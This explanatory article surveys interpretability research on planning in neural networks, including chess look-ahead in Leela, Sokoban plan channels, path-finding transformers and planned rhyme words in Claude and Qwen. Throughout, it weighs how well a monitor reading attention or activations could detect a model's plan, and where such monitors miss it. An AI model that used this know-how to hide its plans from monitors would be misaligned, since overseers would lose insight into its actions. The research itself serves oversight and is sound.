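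Reading this plan from attention means recording the table for L12H12 and finding its largest entry. The reading is correct if that entry is in the row for g6 and the column for h4. This requires no training and very little arithmetic. But the entry only links two squares, and doesn't identify which piece will move to h4 or from where.

Reading the move from activations requires the residual streams of all 64 squares after layer 12 and the square g6, which comes from the network's output. The first step multiplies the stream at g6 by V and each of the 64 streams by U, then takes the dot product of the V result with each of the 64 U results. The square with the highest score should be h4. With h4 fixed, the second step scores all 64 squares again and should choose d4. White's rook is on d4, so the two squares give the complete move, rook from d4 to h4.

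The 92% for activations and the 29.8% for attention come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that activations are far better. The attention test counts a success only if the correct entry is the largest of all 4,096 in the table, most of which are in rows that have nothing to do with g6. Suppose the g6 row puts a weight of 0.5 on h4 and no more than 0.2 on any other square, while the a8 row puts 0.6 on a neighbouring square. The puzzle counts as a miss even though the g6 row points to the right answer. The probe is given g6 in advance and chooses among only 64 squares. An attention test under the same rule would look only at the g6 row. This could raise the 29.8% but not lower it, because the largest entry in the table is also the largest in its row.

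The probe was also trained on the answers to nearly 16,000 puzzles. The attention head L12H12 was not trained to predict the third move, and it may do other things as well. Jenner and colleagues note that one could use its attention score directly as a prediction, but they trained a probe because the head is not optimised for that task.

The probe reads activations, but its design is based on attention. It uses the formula for an attention score with new matrices, and its width of 32 matches the width of Leela's heads. Jenner and colleagues chose this form because of what they had seen in L12H12's attention pattern. The probe performs best after layer 12, when L12H12 has already copied information from h4 to g6, so part of its accuracy may come from matching the copy with the original.

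Plans are also unusually easy to look for in chess, because a future move has a fixed location on the board that a head can attend to before the move is played. In a language model, a word that has not yet been written has no position, so a head could attend only to where the model had stored its plan, such as a line break.

### Where the single head stops working

The puzzle filter favours sacrifices like the knight on g6. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the target square of the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects in the other 17%. In those puzzles, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries.

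In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by this kind of pattern. Each move gets a number for its target square, and a new square gets the next unused number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Cruz then patched every head separately for each puzzle type.

| Type | Where the moves land | Heads that respond most to patching |
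|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's square, the third move elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three land on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The third move lands where the reply did | No head responds strongly |
| 123 | All three land on different squares | No head responds strongly |

Even in 112 puzzles, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.73. This head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, plays a similar role in longer puzzles that don't end in mate.

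So a monitor that read only L12H12 would mostly detect one kind of tactic. The last two rows show that a monitor cannot rely on a single conspicuous head, though attention may still matter in those cases because several heads may contribute. Cruz also trained probes on 12345 puzzles, which begin like the 123 type and continue with two more new squares. The probes identified both players' moves with high accuracy, generally doing best at layer 13. This is better evidence for activations than the comparison between 92% and 29.8%, because no single head is an easy alternative to probes in these puzzles.

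The probes found the opponent's moves even though patching the target squares of those moves had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time cannot detect, or it may encode the moves without ever using them. Some of the probes' accuracy also comes from the board itself, since probes on a random network did notably well on the first two moves.

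Cruz tested for longer look-ahead with 2,200 seven-move puzzles. To collect that many, Cruz had to include puzzles that the weak network found somewhat easier. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe could predict that square slightly better than on a random network. The seventh move appears to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. L12H12 is also involved in the longer lines. If a capture of the 112 kind happens one turn later, the head can move information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. Cruz suggests that the head responds to a pattern of squares regardless of when the pattern occurs, although at least one type of five-move puzzle does not fit this explanation.

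Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play. To find out whether the network represents two lines, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and its own clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified, and they were tested in groups of 36 to 111. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the lines were competing. The result goes beyond look-ahead along a single line, but it doesn't explain how the network compares the two. Sokoban networks allow a cleaner test of search.

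Cruz concedes that none of this can separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The LessWrong post *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* goes further and disputes that the original findings show an algorithm or a form of reasoning at all. The worry is reasonable, because giving up a knight to open a file for a rook is a familiar mating pattern, and a network could learn to associate g6 with h4 without calculating a sequence of moves. The interventions show that the choice of the first move depends on information stored at the third move's square, but not how the network arrived at the third move. That knowledge is unnecessary for a monitor that only has to report which later move the present one depends on, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the ability would extend to positions unlike those in training.

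### Forgotten puzzles

Cruz noticed that in some puzzles L12H12 attended mainly to the squares of a winning line, but the network played a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied such failures on a large scale in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised). They used a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to the activations after an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers. In Leela, this gives a full set of move probabilities after every layer.

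They call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. From the same Lichess puzzles, using similar filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move.

In one of these puzzles, Black can force checkmate in two by giving up the queen on f1. The table shows the probabilities, after several layers, of this move and of the quiet queen move to c8 that Leela finally prefers. Layers are numbered from 0, so the final layer is 14.

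| After layer | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

In the first row, the winning move is already at 45.7% after one layer, when the network has had little chance to compute what follows. The move is a capture, and the early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. A correct move that appears midway and then disappears may therefore not have come from look-ahead.

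Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same progression, with the third move's target square standing out in the middle layers. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching this square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, which was their criterion for look-ahead. Bilinear probes reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the example above, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the final probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

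They also tested whether the intermediate answer depended on this entry, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was on top after layer 13. Cutting the entry displaced the move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles (the similarity to the earlier 29.8% is a coincidence), compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries. Cutting both the entry and the corresponding one in another head, L13H3, displaced the move in 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Even so, simpler heuristics might have been enough in many of the puzzles.

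The network often drops the right move very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still the top choice after the last attention step. Only the final MLP comes after that step, so it must displace the right move in these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for keeping one's own king and pieces safe. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela plays a quiet move instead. To measure the preference, they took terms such as king safety and threats from the hand-written evaluation function of an older engine, Stockfish 8, and computed how much each layer's favoured moves would change those terms. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

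They then used steering to counter this preference. They used positions from ordinary games to compute the average direction in activation space that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and subtracted it from the residual stream at layer 13. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Random directions helped much less.

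The steering result supports their explanation, but steering also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of its effect must therefore be to make Leela more aggressive overall, rather than to release a solution it had already found. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the network implements its caution.

Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its own search, but its caution on the forgotten puzzles does not match those results. On these puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. The preference for caution is presumably sensible in most games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. With search switched on and enough time, the full engine solves these puzzles.

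### A plan that the network does not follow

Detecting a computed plan doesn't show that the network will act on it. On many forgotten puzzles, a monitor of either kind would detect a plan that Leela doesn't follow. For example, a probe at layer 12 could detect that a rook is about to deliver mate, and the entry in L12H12 could link the same two squares, just before Leela makes a quiet queen move.

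In the 63.4% of cases where the final MLP displaces the move, the change comes after the network has computed its last attention pattern, so even recording all 360 heads would not reveal it. Recording activations could reveal it, but only if the recording included the residual stream after the final MLP. A probe around layers 12 and 13, where the third move is easiest to read, would also be too early to detect the change.

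In chess, one can wait for the output. Waiting helps less with a language model, where the planned word or action may be many tokens away and the model could still abandon it. Whether an alarm about an abandoned plan is false depends on the monitor's purpose. It is false if the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions and none was coming. It could still be useful to someone who wants to know what a model is capable of, since one steering vector in one layer was enough to make Leela play most of the moves it had dropped.

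The probe's 79% on forgotten puzzles also depends on information that a working monitor would not have. The probe needs the first move's target square, and Sandmann and colleagues supplied the correct square because Leela had chosen the wrong move. A monitor would have only Leela's choice. In the example, it would use the probe to predict what follows the queen's move to c8, not to find the mate. It could run the probe for every plausible first move, but it would then report several possible plans and need another signal to determine which one the network was going to follow.

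## Planning in Sokoban, mazes and block-stacking

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Puzzles like this suit the comparison because researchers can check a decoded plan, square by square, against the moves the network then makes. The best-studied Sokoban agents have no attention heads, so any plan they form must be in their activations.

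### A route made of arrows

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which learned Sokoban by trial and error and has no built-in model of its rules. DRC is a recurrent convolutional network, so it carries an internal state from one move to the next and updates each square's state mainly from that square and its neighbours. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board, and all three layers update three times before each move.

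Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for one square, which way the agent will next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each probe reads only the 32 activations at its own square, so with five possible answers it has 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, and they improved little when also given the activations at the eight neighbouring squares. The network therefore stores what will happen at a square in the activations for that square. Applying a probe to every square on the board produces a map of arrows, most of which join up into routes from boxes to targets.

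The arrows change as the network computes. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately after the 15 extra updates. In individual levels, arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a longer route replaced an infeasible one. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so their interventions are better evidence.

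The weights a probe uses for one answer form a direction that can also steer the agent. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, then added the "never" direction along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long one. With this edit in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels. The equivalent edit for a box succeeded in 80.6%. When the directions came from untrained probes, the two edits succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

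### Two routes in competition

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a DRC agent's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan can be found without a probe. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, which can be viewed as a map of the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found 59 that represent future movement, such as a channel that is active wherever a box will move right. Clearing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved. Clearing the other 37 caused a 10.5% drop, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the movement channels.

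Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. For box movements, this worked 86.3% of the time, slightly better than the 82.5% for edits made with probes. For the agent's own movements, it worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. They explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Knowing the channels let the researchers read the planning procedure from the network's weights. Activity starts next to boxes and targets. One set of weights extends it in a straight line, and a weaker set lets it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

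In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active at first, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is search in the sense defined earlier, although the network compares the routes crudely. Its channels don't represent route length, and it tends to choose shorter routes because they connect first.

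This is close to ideal for a monitor, because both the agent's plan and a route it is about to reject are visible before it moves.

### Climbing a tree, one layer at a time

Path-finding in a tree also has a single correct plan, and here a transformer can find it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from root to goal. It did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

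A smaller tree might have the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and E→G. The model is at A and the goal is G, so it has to choose between B and C. Those two nodes alone don't determine the right choice, so the model works backwards from the goal.

The first layer's head copies the first node of each edge onto the position of the second, so the position of G in "E→G" now also contains E. It also copies the goal into the final position of the prompt. Each later head then attends to the edge that ends in the most recently copied node, and copies that edge's first node to the final position.

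| Layer | Where the head attends from the final position | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, G | G |
| 2 | G in the edge E→G | E |
| 3 | E in the edge B→E | B |
| 4 | B in the edge A→B | A |

The final position now contains the chain G, E, B, A, and the model can write B. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model performed nearly as well as before.

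The attention patterns show the route in order, along with the edge that justified each step. A probe at the final position could probably recover the nodes after layer 4, but it would not show where they came from, and it would miss any work done at other positions. When the goal is more than five steps away, the model also runs the same climb from other nodes, at positions such as commas whose own content no longer matters, and then merges the pieces at the final position. Patching these positions had a large effect for paths of more than five steps and none for paths of up to four.

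Brinkmann and colleagues had to read the attention patterns before they could train a probe on these partial routes. The patterns are nearly all-or-nothing, so the researchers could see which nodes each position had collected and use those nodes as the probe's labels. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.93, which confirmed that the activations contained the partial routes.

### When the largest weights point away from the answer

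For long paths, the last two heads in this model use a fallback that would mislead anyone who looked only for large attention weights. From the current node, they attend to every edge except those that start there. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its second node and raises the score of its first.

At A in the small tree, the heads attend to B→D, B→E, C→F and E→G. If each of these edges adds one point to the node it starts from and subtracts one from the node it leads to, B scores 2, C scores 1, E scores 0, and D, F and G score −1 each. B and C, the two possible next steps, score highest even though the heads don't attend to the edges leading to them.

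*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports something similar in transformers trained on more general graphs. In some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the small weight on that one carried the information. The researchers therefore tested each weight both by setting it to zero and by raising it to the largest value in its row.

Attention can also look uninformative when the model succeeds. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped graphs, where several branches of equal length leave a centre and one ends at the goal. They measured what share of a small transformer's attention to edges went to the correct branch. With four steps to the goal, the model failed and the share was close to uniform, for example 0.20 with five branches. With three steps, it solved graphs of three, four or five branches, and the share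 was well above uniform. In the attention maps for four and five branches, attention moves from the goal back towards the centre in successive layers. But with two branches the model was also perfect, and the share stayed near one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model follows one branch and, if the goal isn't there, picks the other by elimination.

They inferred this strategy from the attention patterns without removing any weights, and only in the small transformer. Larger models solved somewhat deeper problems without written reasoning. A fine-tuned GPT-4o reached five steps, and GPT-5.4, given three worked examples, reached seven. Whether their attention would trace the route in the same way is unknown.

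### The map of a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examines both attention patterns and activations in the same models. The prompt lists a maze's open connections between neighbouring cells, separated by semicolons, followed by a start and an end. The two best models, named Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, and differ mainly in how they encode token order.

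In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon back to the two cells just listed, apparently gathering the connection in one place. In a separate analysis, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after that layer and found features for individual connections at the semicolons. The results of the two methods agreed. In Stan, the vectors that the heads write closely match the features, and patching a head changes the features for the part of the maze that it handles.

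Attention patterns were clearer in Stan, and activations were clearer in Terry. Stan's heads divide the cells between them in a checkerboard pattern, but Stan represents each connection with two features, one of which is shared by all connections. Terry's heads don't divide the cells as neatly, but a single feature represents each connection almost perfectly. Even when two models perform the same task equally well, whether attention patterns or activations are easier to interpret can depend on a detail of the architecture.

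Spies and colleagues then switched features on and off. Switching on the feature for a connection that was not in the prompt could make the model's path go through a wall. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them. In Stan, switching on the specific feature without the shared one still worked in 35% of cases.

These features describe the maze, though, not the route the model has chosen. A monitor that read them could detect which paths were open, which is already in the prompt, but would still need to identify the chosen route.

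### Block-stacking in language models

Early work on planning in language models faced the same difficulty. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7B on Blocksworld, a task of rearranging stacks of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. The models filled in the colours in plans of up to six steps. They completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans, and the researchers analysed 400 of the correct ones.

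Men and colleagues traced the source of each answer by multiplying every attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. At every step, the final position drew heavily on the description of the goal, and more on recent steps than on earlier ones. They summed this measure over all heads in a layer, so it doesn't show whether particular heads specialise in the goal or in the current state.

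They also probed the activations for the colours of later steps. At the first step, the best probe predicted the colour of the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, against roughly 0.17 for guessing among six colours. The probe might have recovered this colour from the stored goal rather than from a plan, because the sixth step puts a block in its final place and the prompt already describes the final arrangement. The test set also had only 80 examples, so the accuracy has a standard error of almost 0.06.

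Their causal test set the keys of colours in all earlier steps to zero, then restored one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They concluded that the model was not choosing greedily, but a greedy model also has to know which blocks have moved. The colours were also not fully hidden, because a key of zero gives an attention score of zero, which softmax turns into a positive weight.

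In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B on Blocksworld and a second planning environment. Linear probes could classify proposed actions as legal or illegal and recover some, but not all, facts about the current state. In some models, activations separated legal from illegal actions well even though output probabilities separated them poorly. Training on random sequences of legal moves generally produced a more complete representation of the environment than training on optimal plans, perhaps because learning optimal plans may not require representing the other available actions.

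### Goals and routes in a navigating agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that acts, rather than fixed plans. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B received a grid as text, reasoned in writing, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The researchers read the residual stream at three tokens before the reasoning and three after it.

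A probe with one hidden layer labelled the cells of an 11-by-11 grid as wall, open, agent or goal with 75.7% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred and marked several cells near the true goal. They still helped explain the agent's mistakes, since on average 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. A monitor could use these maps to distinguish an agent that is confused about its surroundings from one that is heading somewhere else.

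Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to decode the route from activations by predicting the next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using those from after. For the first five moves together, it was more accurate with activations from before the reasoning, at 7.3%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the longer route towards the immediate move.

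They compared these figures with random guessing, which gets five moves right 0.1% of the time. This is a weak baseline. In an open grid with the goal to the lower right, someone who knew only the goal's direction and chose at random between down and right would match a given five-move route about 3% of the time. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a decodable future path can reflect the structure of the environment, a computation by the model, or a reconstruction by the decoder. Arghal and colleagues partly address reconstruction by the decoder, since larger decoders were not consistently better, but they do not address the structure of the environment.

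It is also unclear whether the agent uses the information the probes decode. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes worked had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the grid or just before the answer. In Sokoban, by contrast, editing one layer redirects the agent.

The goal in these experiments also comes from the prompt. Another of the tests comes closer to detecting a goal that nobody assigned. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The test measured only behaviour, so we don't know whether the activations would have revealed the attraction to the key in advance.

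### Fixed places and moving ones

A small probe works well in Sokoban because, as in chess, every future move has a fixed place on the board. In the tree task, the edges are shuffled, so the next step of the route may be at a different position in every prompt. But the operation of finding the edge that ends in a given node stays the same, and the attention pattern shows it.

Attention shows a route only if the network works through it step by step. In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a model's attention moves along the path through a 39-by-39 maze image as the model predicts the moves. But the transformer in *Spectral Journey* (2025) predicts shortest paths by comparing distances between learned embeddings of edges. It doesn't step through the graph, so its attention probably doesn't trace a path. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) blocked attention to the places between an agent's position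 and its goal, and concluded that the agent does not rely on planning a path. A monitor trained to expect a traced path would miss a capable network that reached the same answer in another way.

Neither attention patterns nor activations reliably reveal planning in language models. In block-stacking, the prompt already contains the colours of future steps, so an attention head can attend to them, but it might only be checking the current state. In the grid, researchers have not shown that the activations that predict the agent's future moves also control them.

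## Planned words found as features in poetry and simple sentences

The strongest evidence that a language model's activations contain a plan that controls what the model writes comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model doesn't plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

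### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features and traced the word "rabbit" back through the resulting graph. An important part of the path ran through the line break after the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. Features on "it", the last token of the first line, activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

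The graph describes a simplified copy of Haiku with its attention patterns held fixed, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is a stronger intervention than zeroing them, and Haiku ended the line with "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the line ended with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. They also injected it at other tokens, one at a time, but it affected the final word only at the line break.

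In a second graph, which starts from the earlier word "like" instead of "rabbit", the same "rabbit" features also activate features for comparisons, which promote "like". When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. In this couplet, the same features cause the last word and shape the words leading up to it, so they meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

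### Beyond one couplet

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected.

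Both of those lines lead up to their last word, but the 70% figure counts only whether a line ended with the injected word. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted as well. The figure is therefore good evidence of forward planning, but it shows little about how often the injected word shaped the rest of the line.

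It also doesn't show how often Haiku plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words. A monitor built on these features would detect no plan in either case.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, using a method that needs no dictionary of features. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors,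 and added the difference to Opus's activations at the line break.

This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Replacing the whole vector had no effect in Opus, but in Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that Opus's plan may matter most at a different layer or may be spread over several tokens.

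In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to try to reproduce the result in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but failed. In one poem whose third line ended in "about", Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability that Gemma would write "around" next stayed at about 5 in 100 million until the injection was at the last token of the prompt, when it jumped to 0.457.

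Jacopin first presented this as a replication, because only one position mattered. But at the last token, the rhyme word is the next token, so the feature only has to promote it, which Nainani and colleagues would call improvisation. A later revision of the paper reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. In Ma and Rui's terms, the line break is a causally active planning site in Haiku but not in these two models.

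Maar and colleagues object that the Haiku evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. Their steering experiments changed the rhyme in 23 open models. In most of these, however, steering worked when applied at the last word of the first line, and only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break.

### "An" before "accountant"

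A couplet takes many tokens to finish, and a line can fit its rhyme more or less well. Hanna and Ameisen therefore began with sentences where the planned word is two tokens ahead and determines a single word before it. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks. Recall here is how often the model chose a given form when the sentence needed it.

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Planned word | Sentences | Recall of the rarer form |
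|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 | "an": above 0.8 at 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 | "is": perfect from 8B |
| el / la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 | "la": never above 0.6 |

In the first task, 77% of the sentences need "a", and the two smallest models chose "a" every time. Their difficulty is probably not with the planned word itself. In the second task, small models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog".

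Hanna and Ameisen searched automatically for planning features at the last token of the prompt, before the article. They counted a feature if it raised the probability of the planned word or its opening letters, or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. Setting these features to zero in sentences that a model got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in sentences that a model got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features did not help.

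Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that need "a", although these had about as many planning features as sentences that need "an". The network encodes the coming noun in these sentences but doesn't use it for the next step, because it can choose "a" by default. A monitor could read the noun from the features in both kinds of sentence, but the choice of article would depend on it only in those that need "an".

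An "accountant" feature could also make "an" more likely without any intermediate step, if the direction it writes to the residual stream happens to resemble the direction for "an". It would then promote both words directly at the output. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but held all other features at their original values, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing them now did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

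The model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar effects. They also tried ten Chinese sentences in which a noun determines the measure word before it, much as English speakers use "loaf" with "bread". When they replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, the measure word changed as expected in up to 52% of cases, and about half as often when they allowed only direct effects. The Spanish task was less successful, mainly because the models had few planning features for it.

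Kim and Lee (2026) report in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* that when a model is about to write "a" or "an", it predicts the coming word and uses that word's sound to choose. They found that three small open models store a word's opening sound along one direction in its embedding. They trained a classifier on words like "apple" and "banana", where spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". It got 41 of 41 right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. When they created artificial tokens and varied only this direction, the models' preferred article shifted from "a" to "an".

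These models have only one to three billion parameters, yet the smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an". The difference may be due to the tasks, since the prompt in the artificial-token test contains the noun in a Chinese sentence to be translated, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's models have to work it out from a description.

The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an", but the 14B model had many in both cases. Counting these features could therefore help predict a mid-sized model's mistakes, but would be much less useful for the largest one.

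### Forward but not backward in Qwen's couplets

To test the models on couplets, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. For example, it followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 8B model ended its line with "undo".

Their graphs contained features for the sounds at the end of the first line. Qwen, for instance, represents "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. To test for forward planning, the researchers multiplied a couplet's own rhyme features by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme at most about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the 14B model rhymes only 60% of the time without interference.

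I think it is weaker evidence of a plan than the Haiku result, though, because a first line ending in "stayed" already contains the "-ayed" sound. Haiku must have computed "rabbit", which appears nowhere in the line about the carrot.

The test for backward planning was mostly negative. Hanna and Ameisen compared the second line a model wrote when steered toward a new rhyme with the one it wrote without steering. They removed the last word from both lines and had the steered model complete them. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line than when completing the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both. Without steering, the models completed the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

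Steering changed the words in the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, it changed them more than random sampling does, but the new words did not clearly suit the new ending.

Maar and colleagues got a more positive result with a fill-in-the-blank test that hides the first line. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs, so the topic of the first line can't explain the whole effect. Hiding the first line probably makes the test more sensitive. Hanna and Ameisen had to keep it visible because they steered there, and a strong push towards a rhyme could mask a weaker influence from the wording.

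Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for one specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even for the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the phrase before it.

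### Features that turn attention back

According to Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen starts the second line with little planning. A few tokens before the end, "near end of line" features become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, which "end of line" features mark. The heads copy the rhyme's sound forward, and the sound features stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

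The researchers identified both kinds of feature by where they are most active. "End of line" features peak just before a line break, and "near end of line" features peak two to four tokens before one. Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets they had originally rhymed every time. Suppressing the "end of line" features at the end of the first line had a similar effect.

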